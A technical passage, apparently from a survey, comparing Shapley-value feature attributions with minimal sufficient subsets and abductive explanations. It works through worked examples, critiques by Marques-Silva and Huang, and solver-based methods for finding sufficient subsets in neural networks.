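### Opposite sentiments that cancel

The model gives "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste" an overall score of 1, because the 0.6 for smell and the −0.6 for taste cancel. Camburu and colleagues give {amazing, appearance} as the minimal subset, which omits the smell and the taste although the model scored both. They argue that a user may well want to know about the cancellation.

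Shapley values do include the missing words. The paper's figure gives 0.52 for "amazing", 0.40 for "good", −0.23 for "bad", 0.15 for "smell", 0.12 for "appearance" and 0.03 for "taste". Applying the printed rules to all 64 subsets gives slightly different values of 0.63, 0.33, −0.30, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.03. Both sets support the paper's point that "good" and "bad" have opposite signs but don't cancel exactly, and that "taste" looks far less important than "smell" even though the model treats all three aspects alike.

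The rules also produce two minimal sufficient subsets that are missing from the figure, {amazing, smell} and {amazing, taste}. If "appearance" is masked and "smell" is present, "amazing" applies to the smell instead, and the score is still 1. The same happens with "taste", although "amazing" describes neither the smell nor the taste in the review.

### When masking a word changes what another word means

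Camburu and colleagues call such effects *artefacts* of removing features. Their clearest example for Shapley values is "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", which the smell model scores at −0.3. The only minimal subset is {peculiar, smell}, which matches how most people would explain the score. The Shapley values are −0.29 for "smell", 0.26 for "Tastes", −0.14 for "horrible" and −0.13 for "peculiar". "Tastes" therefore gets twice as much credit, in absolute terms, as "peculiar", the word that describes the smell.

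This happens because, with "Tastes" masked, smell is the only aspect "horrible" can describe, so the model's score falls to −1. Adding "Tastes" back raises the score to −0.3, so "Tastes" gets a positive attribution even though the model doesn't rate taste.

Replacing "horrible" with "amazing" leaves the smell score and the minimal subset unchanged. But the Shapley value of "Tastes" goes from 0.26 to −0.33, because the word now keeps the praise from applying to the smell. "Amazing" gets 0.17, "peculiar" −0.15 and "smell" 0.02. The paper's figure instead gives "Tastes" 0.02, "amazing" 0.05, "peculiar" −0.27 and "smell" −0.10. A sign error probably explains the difference. With "Tastes" masked, the other three words should score 0.7, and changing that score to −0.7 reproduces all four printed values. The correct values support the paper's point more strongly, because they give "Tastes" the largest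 Shapley value in magnitude.

Masking can also create a spurious subset. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the second "amazing" describes the smell. Masking "smell" makes the second "amazing" apply to the taste instead, so the taste model has two minimal subsets, one for each "amazing". The Shapley values are more helpful here, at 0.58 for "Tastes", 0.42 for the first "amazing", 0.08 for the second and −0.08 for "smell". The figure shows a prediction of 0.6 for this review, but the model's rules give "amazing" a score of 1, and the four Shapley values also add up to 1.

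### What a stricter test of sufficiency changes

All these examples use the baseline test of sufficiency, with every other word masked. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* also defines a *super-sufficient* subset, which must stay sufficient whichever other features the analyst adds back. With a fixed baseline, this is the strict test restricted to two values per word, present or masked. It gives different answers for three of the beer reviews:

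| Review | Minimal subsets with all other words masked | Minimal subsets that stay sufficient when any words return |
|---|---|---|
| "Tastes good, refreshing" (taste) | {Tastes, good}, {Tastes, refreshing} | the same two |
| "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing" (taste) | "Tastes" with either "amazing" | "Tastes" with the first "amazing" |
| "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" (smell) | {peculiar, smell} | {Tastes, peculiar, smell} |
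| Amazing appearance, good smell, bad taste (overall) | "amazing" with any one aspect word | {amazing, appearance, good, smell} |

The spurious subset in the second row disappears, because the taste score falls to 0 if "smell" returns without the first "amazing". In the last row, the explanation now includes the good smell, because without it, bringing back the bad taste would lower the overall score to 0.4. The explanation still leaves out the bad taste, since the score is 1 with or without it once the other four words are fixed.

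The third row gives some reason to doubt the word "artefact". The model uses "Tastes" to determine that "horrible" is not about the smell, so "Tastes" belongs to the stricter explanation, and a positive Shapley value for it is reasonable. The −0.14 for "horrible" is harder to justify, because "horrible" has no effect on the smell score when "Tastes" is present.

Allowing any word in the free positions would be even stricter. For the first film review, {nice} would no longer be enough, because the other positions could contain "very good" and raise the score to 0.9. For the second, {good, very} would still be enough, because no other words can change the outcome of the first rule.

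### The smaller of two numbers

Camburu and colleagues found only one earlier hint that a prediction could have two correct explanations. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, considers a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs. The inputs are 1 and 3, with baselines of 0. Changing only one input from its baseline leaves the output at 0, and changing both raises it to 1, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

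Integrated gradients gives the first input all the credit. Along the straight line from the baseline, the second input is always three times the first, so the minimum is always the first input. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) notes that the method computes Aumann–Shapley values, which extend Shapley's idea to infinitely many players who each contribute almost nothing. Here the players are tiny pieces of the two inputs, added in proportion, and only the first input's pieces increase the minimum. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

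The example doesn't quite match the contrast between Shapley values and sufficient subsets. Its only minimal sufficient subset contains both inputs, so the integrated gradients result differs from that subset as well as from the Shapley values. The difference also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is 2 for both inputs, the output falls from 2 to 1. The first input alone is sufficient, and integrated gradients and Shapley values both assign −1 to it and 0 to the second input.

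### Are there two correct explanations?

Camburu and colleagues call the two kinds of explanation different "ground truths" and let users choose between them. They object to experiments that rank subset methods and Shapley methods by how well they find "the" important features. They also suggest that Lundberg and Lee's user study, which asked people to divide credit for the output of a maximum function, wrongly implies that only the Shapley answer is right.

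Their examples do show that the explanations can differ even when both are calculated correctly. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) relate the two in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*. If v(S) is the probability that fixing the features in S keeps a yes-or-no prediction, a feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding it to a random subset increases that probability. Both explanations therefore summarise the values of v(S). Shapley values average the differences between them, while minimal sufficient subsets are the smallest groups of features for which v(S) reaches a threshold. Watson and colleagues consider minimal sufficient subsets more transparent and more informative, but the cancelling review shows that they can leave out a large part of what the model did.

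"Ground truth" is still too strong a term for either explanation, because the ground truth about these models is their rules and both explanations use only the outputs. Camburu and colleagues describe minimal subsets as the features the model uses on the instance in isolation. This fits the film reviews, where the model stops at the first rule that applies. It doesn't fit the second "amazing", which is in a minimal subset although the model never used it when scoring the full review for taste.

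They also suggest that the two explanations work better together. For the first film review, a user with both could tell that "nice" is enough and that "good" is redundant here but matters to the model in other reviews. This is sound. Since only two words affect the score, a user who has the Shapley values and knows that "nice" alone scores 0.7 can work out that "good" alone scores 0.6. For the cancelling review, the subset shows that the other words add nothing overall, while their positive and negative Shapley values suggest that they cancel.

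Even with three words, Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets together can fail to distinguish two models. Suppose another model agrees with the original on every version of the second film review except two. It gives "good" alone 0 instead of 0.6, and "nice" with "very" 0.1 instead of 0.7. The Shapley values are still 0.417, 0.367 and 0.117, because lowering the scores of a subset and its complement by the same amount never changes them. The only minimal sufficient subset is still {good, very}. A user with both explanations couldn't tell whether the model gives "good" alone 0.6 or 0. With so few relevant words, the scores of all eight subsets would be more useful than either summary.

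### From written rules to trained networks

A hand-written model can refute a general claim about explanations, such as the claim that every prediction has one correct set of important features, but it can't show how often trained networks behave the same way. Camburu and colleagues argue that their rules are realistic because networks learn simple shortcuts. *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper with the same film example, cites networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. These may rely heavily on single words, for instance by treating "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction.

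The thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* cautions that simple models may be easier to explain than real networks. A method that fails on a three-line program has a weakness, but success there is little evidence that it will work on a large network.

*Can I Trust the Explainer?* tests explainers on trained networks whose reasoning is partly known. In each network, a selector picks some words from a beer review, and a predictor scores the beer from those words alone. The researchers trained one network each for appearance, aroma and palate, using a collection of about 100,000 reviews.

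The unselected words could still influence the score through a hidden code. For example, the selector might pick only "very" whenever a review contains "very good", and the predictor might learn to raise the score when it receives "very". To rule this out, the researchers ran the network again on the selected words alone and kept a review only if the selector picked all of them again. This removed 16 per cent of the appearance reviews, 72 per cent of the aroma reviews and 39 per cent of the palate reviews. They then kept only reviews with at least one clearly relevant word, which is a selected word whose removal changes the score by 0.1 or more. About 44,600 reviews remained, most with only one or two such words.

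The explainers tested were KernelSHAP, LIME (which fits a simple linear model to altered copies of the input) and L2X, a subset method that learns to pick a fixed number of informative words. An explainer made an error if it ranked an unselected word above a clearly relevant one.

| Method | Error measure | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Top word unselected | 4.2% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
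| KernelSHAP | Top word unselected | 4.7% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| L2X | Top word unselected | 6.6% | 13.0% | 12.8% |
| LIME | At least one error | 24.4% | 32.1% | 13.9% |
| KernelSHAP | At least one error | 16.8% | 13.5% | 9.2% |
| L2X | At least one error | 28.9% | 31.6% | 29.8% |

The test favours the subset view, since exact Shapley values would count as wrong for ranking "nice" above "very". Yet KernelSHAP made fewer errors than L2X on both measures for all three aspects. One explanation in the thesis is that the reviews may contain few redundant words, or that the selector picks most of them, so the two kinds of explanation rarely conflict here. Another is that L2X needs to know in advance how many words matter. The researchers gave it 23, 18 and 13 words for the three aspects, based on passages that people had highlighted, while the networks selected an average of about 17, 11 and 9. The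 result is therefore weak evidence on whether minimal subsets are better explanations than Shapley values. It suggests that reversals like that of "nice" and "very" may be uncommon in such reviews, though the test can't separate them from KernelSHAP's sampling error.

Other researchers build models with a known structure to test explainers. In *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) derive the correct contributions from a model's additive structure. They find that an explanation can be accurate and still give individual features the wrong importance. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) compile human-readable programs into transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The programs' tasks include sorting and parenthesis checking.

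Compiling the film rules in this way would produce a more realistic network. Its exact Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets would match those of the original rules if it gave the same output for every masked review, because these explanations depend only on a model's outputs. Compiled networks are more useful for testing methods that use a model's internals, such as Deep SHAP, whose scores can change when the same function is implemented differently.

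## Exact calculation on small models

We can write a classifier with a few yes-or-no features as a table with one row for each possible input. A computer can use this table to find the exact Shapley values and every abductive explanation without sampling. For each subset S of the features, it selects the rows that match the instance on S. The average output of these rows is v(S), and S is sufficient in the strict sense if they all have the same output as the instance. In a series of papers that began in 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva used this method to compare features' scores with their relevance (a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation). They found many predictions for which an irrelevant feature gets a larger score than a relevant one.

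The scores here are exact, so this finding is separate from the wrong rankings produced by the SHAP software. The choice between the marginal and conditional versions doesn't matter, since all inputs are again treated as equally likely. Any disagreement therefore comes from what the two kinds of explanation measure.

### A feature that decides the output and scores zero

Marques-Silva and colleagues describe a model with two features that outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. When feature 1 is 0, the output is 1 − 6α if feature 2 is 0 and 1 + 2α if feature 2 is 1, where α is any number except 0. The instance to be explained is (1, 1). Fixing feature 1 at 1 guarantees an output of 1, but fixing feature 2 at 1 does not, so {1} is the only abductive explanation and feature 2 is irrelevant.

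With α = 1/4, the value of each subset is as follows:

| Features held | Matching inputs | Their outputs | v(S) | v(S) for any α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | −1/2, 3/2, 1, 1 | 3/4 | 1 − α |
| {1} | (1,0), (1,1) | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | (0,1), (1,1) | 3/2, 1 | 5/4 | 1 + α |
| {1, 2} | (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding feature 1 first raises the value from 3/4 to 1, and adding it second lowers the value from 5/4 to 1. These changes average to 0, which is its Shapley value. Feature 2 adds 1/2 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 1/4. For other values of α, the scores of features 1 and 2 are 0 and α. Feature 2 can therefore have a score of any size although it is irrelevant, while feature 1, which determines the output, always scores 0.

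Comparing the instance with one baseline at a time shows where the cancellation comes from:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 3/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

Feature 1 raises the output compared with (0,0) and lowers it by the same amount compared with (0,1), so a zero score here means that the feature's effects cancel out, not that it has no effect. Using a single baseline doesn't reliably fix the ranking. Feature 2 still gets twice as much credit as feature 1 with the baseline (0,0), although feature 1 gets all the credit with (0,1).

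Marques-Silva and colleagues also give a decision tree with four yes-or-no features, where the instance has all four equal to 1 and the output is 1. The only abductive explanation is {1, 2}, but features 1 and 2 both have Shapley values of exactly 0, while the irrelevant features 3 and 4 have values of −0.042 and −0.208. The values add up to −0.25, so the tree's average output is 1.25, and some of its classes must have numbers above 1.

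### Seven kinds of mismatch

Shapley values can also give an irrelevant feature the largest score when a classifier outputs only 0 or 1. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) analyze a decision tree with four features that outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. It is like an alarm that sounds when a maintenance switch is off and exactly one of three sensors is triggered.

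In this instance, the switch is off, no sensor is triggered and the alarm is silent. The three quiet sensors guarantee silence whatever the switch position, but no two of them do. The three sensors therefore form the only abductive explanation, and the switch is irrelevant. But the switch has a Shapley value of 0.172, while each sensor has −0.120. The switch gets its score because fixing it to off raises the proportion of inputs that sound the alarm from 3 in 16 to 3 in 8.

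To see how common such cases are, Huang and Marques-Silva went through every yes-or-no function of four features. Leaving out the two constant ones, there are 65,534 functions with 16 inputs each, or 1,048,544 predictions. The two researchers define seven kinds of mismatch, comparing the sizes of scores without regard to sign:

| Mismatch in one prediction | Functions with at least one case | Cases per 100 predictions |
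|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 75 |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10 |
| An irrelevant and a relevant feature have non-zero scores with the same sign | 55.03% | 10 |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4.1 |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign | 11.65% | 1.1 |
| A relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one does not | 3.96% | 0.55 |
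| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1.90% | 0.16 |

The papers emphasise the percentages of functions, but these count a function as affected even if only one of its 16 predictions shows the mismatch. The last column divides the number of reported cases by the number of predictions. For some kinds of mismatch, one prediction can contain several cases, so these figures are upper limits on the share of predictions affected. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in at most about a tenth of predictions. An irrelevant feature has the largest score in about one prediction in 600.

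Testing every function in this way is feasible only for a few features, so Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that mismatches also occur in larger models. For any number of features that is four or more, they construct a function and an input for which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. For any odd number that is three or more, they construct a function and an input for which a relevant feature scores zero.

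The smallest zero-score example can be described as a lender with two branches, one that reads only credit report A and one that reads only credit report B. An applicant with two good reports applies at the branch that reads B and gets the loan. The abductive explanations are a good report B together with the branch, and the two good reports together, so the branch is relevant. If all inputs are equally likely, report A scores 1/8, report B scores 3/8 and the branch scores 0. Learning the branch when only report A is known lowers the chance of approval from 3/4 to 1/2, because that branch does not read report A. Learning it when only report B is known raises the chance from 3/4 to 1. Learning it when neither or both reports are known changes nothing, so the branch's effects cancel.

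The larger constructions use the same design, with two copies of a function and an extra feature that chooses between them. They prove that the mismatch can occur for every odd number of features but give little information about how common it is. For five features, the proof guarantees that a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero in at least 14 of about 4.3 billion functions. Huang and Marques-Silva call their lower bounds fairly loose, so the true number could be far higher.

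### Trained and published classifiers

The rates in the enumeration may not apply to real classifiers, which are not random picks from a list of all functions. Huang and Marques-Silva checked the six decision trees they had trained for their comparison with the SHAP software. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) added two published decision trees and five decision diagrams, which are like trees but let different paths rejoin. The table gives the share of inputs for which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one.

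| Classifier | Features | Inputs tested | Inputs with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| corral tree | 6 | 64 | 25.0% |
| mux6 tree | 6 | 64 | 59.4% |
| threeOf9 tree | 9 | 512 | 56.6% |
| xd6 tree | 9 | 512 | 56.3% |
| mofn_3_7_10 tree | 10 | 1,024 | 3.1% |
| parity5+5 tree | 10 | 1,024 | 32.3% |
| Published meningitis tree | 9 | 768 | 19.7% |
| Textbook tree for ripeness | 6 | 486 | 16.9% |
| Five decision diagrams | 6 or 8 | 66 to 200 each | 11.5% to 33.3% |

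Most of these rates are higher than the 10 per cent in the enumeration, so the mismatch also occurs in functions that weren't designed to produce it. Some of the errors are large. For one input to the xd6 tree, two irrelevant features rank second and third, ahead of six of the seven relevant ones. However, no relevant feature scored zero in any of the six trained trees.

The meningitis tree gives an example of a mismatch between Shapley values and abductive explanations. The tree outputs 1 for a patient who is over five years old, lives in a rural area, and has neither vomiting nor petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin). This prediction has two abductive explanations: age with rural area, and age with the absence of vomiting. Petechiae appear in neither, but their absence has a Shapley value of −0.143, which is larger in magnitude than the 0.045 for rural area and for the absence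 of vomiting.

For another patient, who lives in a city and has petechiae, the area is relevant but scores exactly zero. Petechiae alone guarantee this patient's output, and the area appears only in a longer explanation that also includes age, seizures and headache. Relevance is a yes-or-no property, so it does not distinguish the area from petechiae, which score 0.137. Few doctors would want an explanation that treated the two as equally important.

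### Whether the mismatch is an error

The Shapley values in these examples satisfy all the Shapley axioms. In the two-feature model, feature 2 changes the output from −1/2 to 3/2 when feature 1 is 0, so it isn't a null player. Its score correctly reflects how knowing its value shifts the average output. A defender of SHAP can say that the method is meant to measure this shift, not sufficiency. Camburu and colleagues' distinction between the two kinds of explanation supports this reply.

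The most common mismatch, a non-zero score for an irrelevant feature, is easy to defend. For example, the rejected loan applicant's low income makes her clean debt record and her guarantor irrelevant. If all eight forms are equally common, her income scores −11/24, and her debt record and guarantor score 1/24 each. A sensible reading is that these two counted slightly in her favour but her income outweighed them, which she might well want to know.

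The signs of the scores also explain much of the misranking. In the alarm example, the switch's positive score means that having it off made an alarm more likely, while the sensors' negative scores mean that they made it less likely. The negative scores are the ones that bear on why the alarm stayed silent, and they belong to exactly the three relevant features. Similarly, the meningitis patient's absence of petechiae counted against an output of 1, but the tree output 1 anyway. In the enumeration, requiring the two features to have scores of the same sign removes 89 per cent of the cases in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one.

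Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because the irrelevant feature plays no part in producing the output of 0 or in changing it to 1. That is true of the alarm, but it mostly restates the disagreement, because a feature can count against an outcome without being able to change it. The remaining 11 per cent of cases are harder to defend, and so are relevant features that score zero. In the loan example, looking at the signs of the scores would not show the applicant that the branch mattered.

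Some of the most striking examples depend on treating class labels as quantities. Huang and Marques-Silva construct a classifier with three yes-or-no features that outputs class 1 if feature 1 is 1. Otherwise it outputs the number of the highest feature equal to 1, or 0 if there is none. For the input (1, 0, 0), the scores are −1/24, −1/6 and −7/24, so feature 1, the only relevant feature, ranks last by magnitude. But these scores are computed from average class numbers, which mean nothing if the classes are merely names. If the analyst instead explains whether the class is 1, feature 1 scores 1/2 and the other two score 0. The same change gives scores of 1/2 and 0 in the two-feature model. Marques-Silva and colleagues themselves say that an expected value is ill-defined when classes are categories.

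This repair does not help with classifiers that output only 0 or 1. For these classifiers, testing whether the prediction stays the same either leaves the scores unchanged or reverses all their signs, so the counts in the enumeration do not change.

### Equally likely inputs and constructed cases

The assumption that all inputs are equally likely affects the scores but not relevance, which depends only on which inputs are possible. In the alarm example, this assumption puts the maintenance switch on half the time. If the switch is on only 5 per cent of the time and the sensors are still coin flips, the switch scores 0.017 and each sensor −0.124, so the switch, which is irrelevant, falls from first place to last. The switch ranks first only if it is on more than about 35 per cent of the time.

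As a test case, the published meningitis tree has the same weakness, because half of its 768 equally weighted patients are in a coma and half have seizures. Averaging over real patients would give different scores and perhaps fewer mismatches, though possibly more. It can't remove the problem altogether, since the switch has a non-zero score as long as it is sometimes on.

A related objection is that the critics chose or built their examples to make Shapley values look bad. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that "no sound theory can withstand a single counterexample". This is a good answer to anyone who claims that Shapley scores always agree with relevance, but it is less effective against someone who uses the scores as a rough guide and needs to know how often they mislead. The enumeration doesn't show how often that happens in practice, because it gives every possible function equal weight,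 and most functions of four features follow no simple pattern. Only 166 of the 65,534 functions are monotone like the bank's program, meaning that their output never falls when a feature changes from 0 to 1.

Huang and Marques-Silva leave open which families of classifiers never produce misleading scores. Monotone models are a partial answer, because they never give a relevant feature a score of zero when the features are independent and every input is possible. Under those conditions, fixing a feature at 1 never lowers a monotone model's average output, and fixing it at 0 never raises it. If the model uses the feature, fixing that feature and no others changes the average. The feature's marginal contributions therefore can't cancel out.

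When every feature of the instance is 1, as for the approved loan applicant, every feature that a monotone model uses is relevant, so a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Monotonicity prevents the worst mismatches between score and relevance, but irrelevant features can still outrank relevant ones for other inputs, so the scores don't measure relevance.

All the counts above use averages over inputs, so using a baseline instead might avoid the mismatches. However, Huang and Marques-Silva say they found far more mismatches with baselines than with averages in initial experiments, though they give no figures. As in the two-feature model, the result can also depend entirely on which baseline the analyst picks.

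### The case for relevance

The critics' best reply to the claim that SHAP simply measures something else is that its scores could mislead someone who wants to change a prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva consider *adversarial examples*, defined here as inputs that get a different prediction after changes to a minimal set of features. They prove that a feature belongs to some such minimal set if and only if it is relevant, so changing a prediction never requires changing an irrelevant feature. In the two-feature model, changing feature 1 changes the output and changing feature 2 does not, although feature 2 gets all the credit. In the alarm example, triggering any one sensor sets off the alarm, while flipping the switch has no effect.

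The proof follows from a link between abductive and contrastive explanations. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of features that could change the prediction if they took other values while the rest stayed fixed. For the approved loan applicant, these sets are {income} and {debt record, guarantor}. Every abductive explanation must share at least one feature with each of them, because otherwise the prediction could change while the whole abductive explanation stayed fixed. The same features appear across both kinds of explanation, so a relevant feature can help both to guarantee the prediction and to change it.

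Huang and Marques-Silva also challenge what defenders of Shapley values have said about them. In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get a contribution of zero. This claim is true by the null-player axiom if "influence" means changing the average output for some subset, but the examples refute it if the word means helping to determine this particular prediction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko didn't define the word formally, and Huang and Marques-Silva argue that readers will give it its ordinary meaning. They add that they would be mystified if the scores had any meaning in such cases that wasn't misleading.

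Shapley scores correctly measure a definite quantity, the average shift in output, so the criticism goes too far. But the critics are right that people rarely want to know this quantity for its own sake. A user who treats the highest score as the reason for a decision, or a score of zero as proof that a feature played no part, can be wrong even when the software makes no error.

### From a flawed concept to a flawed value function

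The critics have changed their account of what is wrong with Shapley values. In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed. They suggested that the problem was counting every subset of features, because any coalition can form in a game but some sets of features should have no bearing on an explanation. That year, NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that had published the original SHAP paper, rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*. *Communications of the ACM* accepted a heavily revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*.

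By 2025, Marques-Silva and colleagues blamed the value function instead. They proposed keeping Shapley's formula but replacing the average output with a value based on sufficiency. This fits the two-feature model well, where feature 1's score is zero because v({2}) is 5/4, higher than the output of 1 being explained. Adding feature 1 to feature 2 therefore lowers the value, which cancels feature 1's positive contribution. A value function that only recorded whether the output was certain to stay at 1 could not produce that cancellation.

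In their first paper, Huang and Marques-Silva had doubted that changing the value function would help, but their argument was about how hard the scores would be to compute. They noted that a score equal to zero for irrelevant features and no others would reveal which features are relevant. Deciding relevance is NP-complete for deterministic, decomposable circuits, the same models for which Arenas and colleagues can compute ordinary Shapley values in polynomial time. Such scores can therefore exist, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute them in polynomial time for all of these circuits.

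## Finding sufficient subsets in trained models

Most trained models have too many features for a computer to test every subset, so methods for these models search for one or a few sufficient subsets. Some methods prove that the subset they return is sufficient, and others only test it on a sample of altered inputs.

### Freeing one feature at a time

The simplest search is the *deletion algorithm*, which starts with every feature fixed and tries to free each one in turn. A feature stays free only if the features still fixed guarantee the prediction.

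For the approved loan applicant, suppose the algorithm tries freeing the guarantor first. High income and no debt still ensure approval, so the guarantor stays free. Freeing either of the other two features could then lead to a rejection, so the algorithm returns {a, b}, high income and no debt.

Under the strict test, the result is always minimal. If freeing a feature breaks the guarantee, freeing more features cannot restore it, so every feature the algorithm kept is still needed at the end.

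The minimal subset the algorithm finds depends on the order in which it tries to free features. For example, the university looks at work experience, a first application, the entrance exam and grades. If the algorithm frees work experience first, it ends with the other three features, but if it frees the first application and then the exam, it ends with only work experience and grades. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues start with the pixels whose changes affect the output least, because these are the most likely to stay free.

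The argument for minimality fails when a baseline replaces the absent features. Suppose a model outputs x₁ + x₂ − x₃, the instance is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is all zeros. The output is 1. Setting x₁ or x₂ to 0 lowers it to 0, and setting x₃ to 0 raises it to 2. Deleting any one feature changes the output, so the algorithm keeps all three. But x₁ alone also gives 1, because the effects of deleting x₂ and x₃ cancel out, so the algorithm's answer is three times as large as necessary. Under the strict test, all three features are necessary if they are binary.

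### The masking and sampling methods of 2018 and 2019

Carter and colleagues mask features one at a time until none are left, to avoid stopping too early. At each step, they mask the feature whose removal leaves the output highest. They then restore features in reverse order until the output reaches the threshold τ.

With a threshold of 1, the software masks x₃ first, which leaves an output of 2. It might then mask x₁, leaving 1, and finally x₂, leaving 0. Restoring x₂ brings the output back to 1, so the software returns {x₂}. Masking every input before restoring any matters more for real networks. For one image of a 9, the network's confidence fell below the threshold of 0.7 and later recovered as the software masked more pixels. Stopping when confidence first fell below the threshold would have given a much larger subset.

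Carter and colleagues prove that every feature in the subset their software returns is needed for that subset to be sufficient, and that no sufficient subset checked during the sweep was smaller. A smaller one could still exist among the subsets the sweep did not check. The software then masks the whole subset and repeats the search on the remaining features, stopping when they no longer reach the threshold together. In the example, the remaining features x₁ and x₃ together give 0, so the search ends without reporting {x₁}, although x₁ alone is sufficient.

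The method was tested on networks that rate beers from written reviews. For strong ratings of aroma, the median sufficient subset contained 3.9 per cent of the text and the largest 17.3 per cent. Most reviews had only one or two non-overlapping subsets. Ranking words by integrated gradients and adding them in that order until the rating reached the threshold took a median of 7.7 per cent of the text, and 89.7 per cent in the worst case.

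Anchors, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, uses sampling to estimate a rule's *precision*, the probability that the prediction stays the same when the rule holds. In the earlier example where nine in ten applicants have no debt and six in ten have a guarantor, the rule "high income" has a precision of 96 per cent, just above the required 95. But 100 draws give a standard error of about 2 percentage points, too large to tell the two figures apart. With 10,000 draws, the error falls to about 0.2 points. Adding "no debt" would raise the precision to 100 per cent but lower the rule's *coverage*, the share of inputs to which it applies, by a tenth.

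Learned selectors such as L2X train a second network to pick the features, so they don't need a new search for each input. INVASE, from 2019, also lets the number of selected features vary between inputs. Once trained, these selectors are very fast, but the procedure doesn't check that the selected features are sufficient for the particular input.

### Proofs for neural networks

A program called a solver proves that a subset is sufficient by showing that no counterexample exists. The deletion algorithm requires one proof attempt per feature.

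Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, found sufficient subsets for networks whose neurons either fire or do not fire at each time step. Every pixel is also on or off, so the proofs cover every setting of the pixels outside the subset. The networks have one hidden layer and classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images with 784 pixels each.

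| Task | Hidden neurons | Mean time | Mean pixels in subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three digits | 8 | 192 s | 98 |
| Three digits | 16 | 483 s | 214 |
| Three digits | 32 | 491 s | 164 |
| Ten digits | 32 | 1.0 h | 280 |
| Ten digits | 64 | 0.78 h | 432 |
| Ten digits | 128 | 0.27 h | 437 |

These times are for a solver that handles whole-number arithmetic directly. With the three-digit networks translated into pure logic instead, each explanation took between 6 and 11 hours. The largest network was the fastest to explain of the ten-digit ones, perhaps because its explanations fix more than half of the pixels, which leaves fewer free pixels for the solver to check.

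Kar and colleagues also ran the SHAP library on their networks. On average, 47 per cent of the pixels that SHAP scored above a chosen threshold had no connection to the hidden layer. Such pixels cannot affect the output, so no abductive explanation can include them. They attribute this result to SHAP's treatment of the network as a black box, but estimation error is a better explanation, because by the null-player axiom the exact marginal Shapley values of these pixels would be zero. The share fell from 57 to 37 per cent when the sample grew from 10,000 to a million, which supports this explanation.

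To reduce the computation needed for larger networks, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* merges neurons that behave alike into a smaller *abstract* network. For each class, the abstract network outputs a range that contains the original network's output. If the lowest value for the predicted class is above the highest value for every other class, the subset being tested is sufficient for the original network too.

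If the ranges overlap, the small network isn't enough to determine whether the feature has to stay fixed. The algorithm takes an input on which the small network might fail and runs it through the original. If the original's prediction changes, the feature has to stay fixed. Otherwise the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. It starts with 10 per cent of the neurons and adds another 10 per cent each time.

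Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified network that has three inputs and two classes. With only the third input fixed, the abstract network gives ranges of 17 to 59 for the predicted class and 4 to 28 for the other. These overlap, so the check is inconclusive. After one neuron is split from the merged group, the ranges are 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, which don't overlap, so the third input alone is sufficient.

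They compared this method with the ordinary deletion algorithm on MNIST and two colour-image datasets, CIFAR-10 (everyday objects and animals) and GTSRB (German road signs). The weight counts below follow from the layer sizes listed in the paper.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the network | 0.4 million | 4.2 million | 0.6 million |
| Pixels in the image | 784 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
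| Time limit for the next two rows | 100 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s |
| Subset size, ordinary deletion | 409 | 449 | 502 |
| Subset size, with abstraction | 204 | 308 | 231 |
| Mean full running time, ordinary deletion | 208 s | 1,838 s | 6.5 h |
| Mean full running time, with abstraction | 122 s | 1,181 s | 2.8 h |

Abstraction saves between 36 and 56 per cent of the time, but both methods return the same subset when there is no time limit. The subsets differ in size under a limit because many runs are cut short, and the faster method has freed more pixels by then. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verification remains limited for state-of-the-art models.

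These proofs are also weaker than those of Kar and colleagues, because they cover only changes to each free pixel of at most 0.01 for MNIST and GTSRB and 0.001 for CIFAR-10. The largest network here has about 4 million weights, but its guarantee holds only in a tiny region around the input. The guarantee that covers all possible images is for a network with 128 hidden neurons.

### Networks trained to output their own subsets

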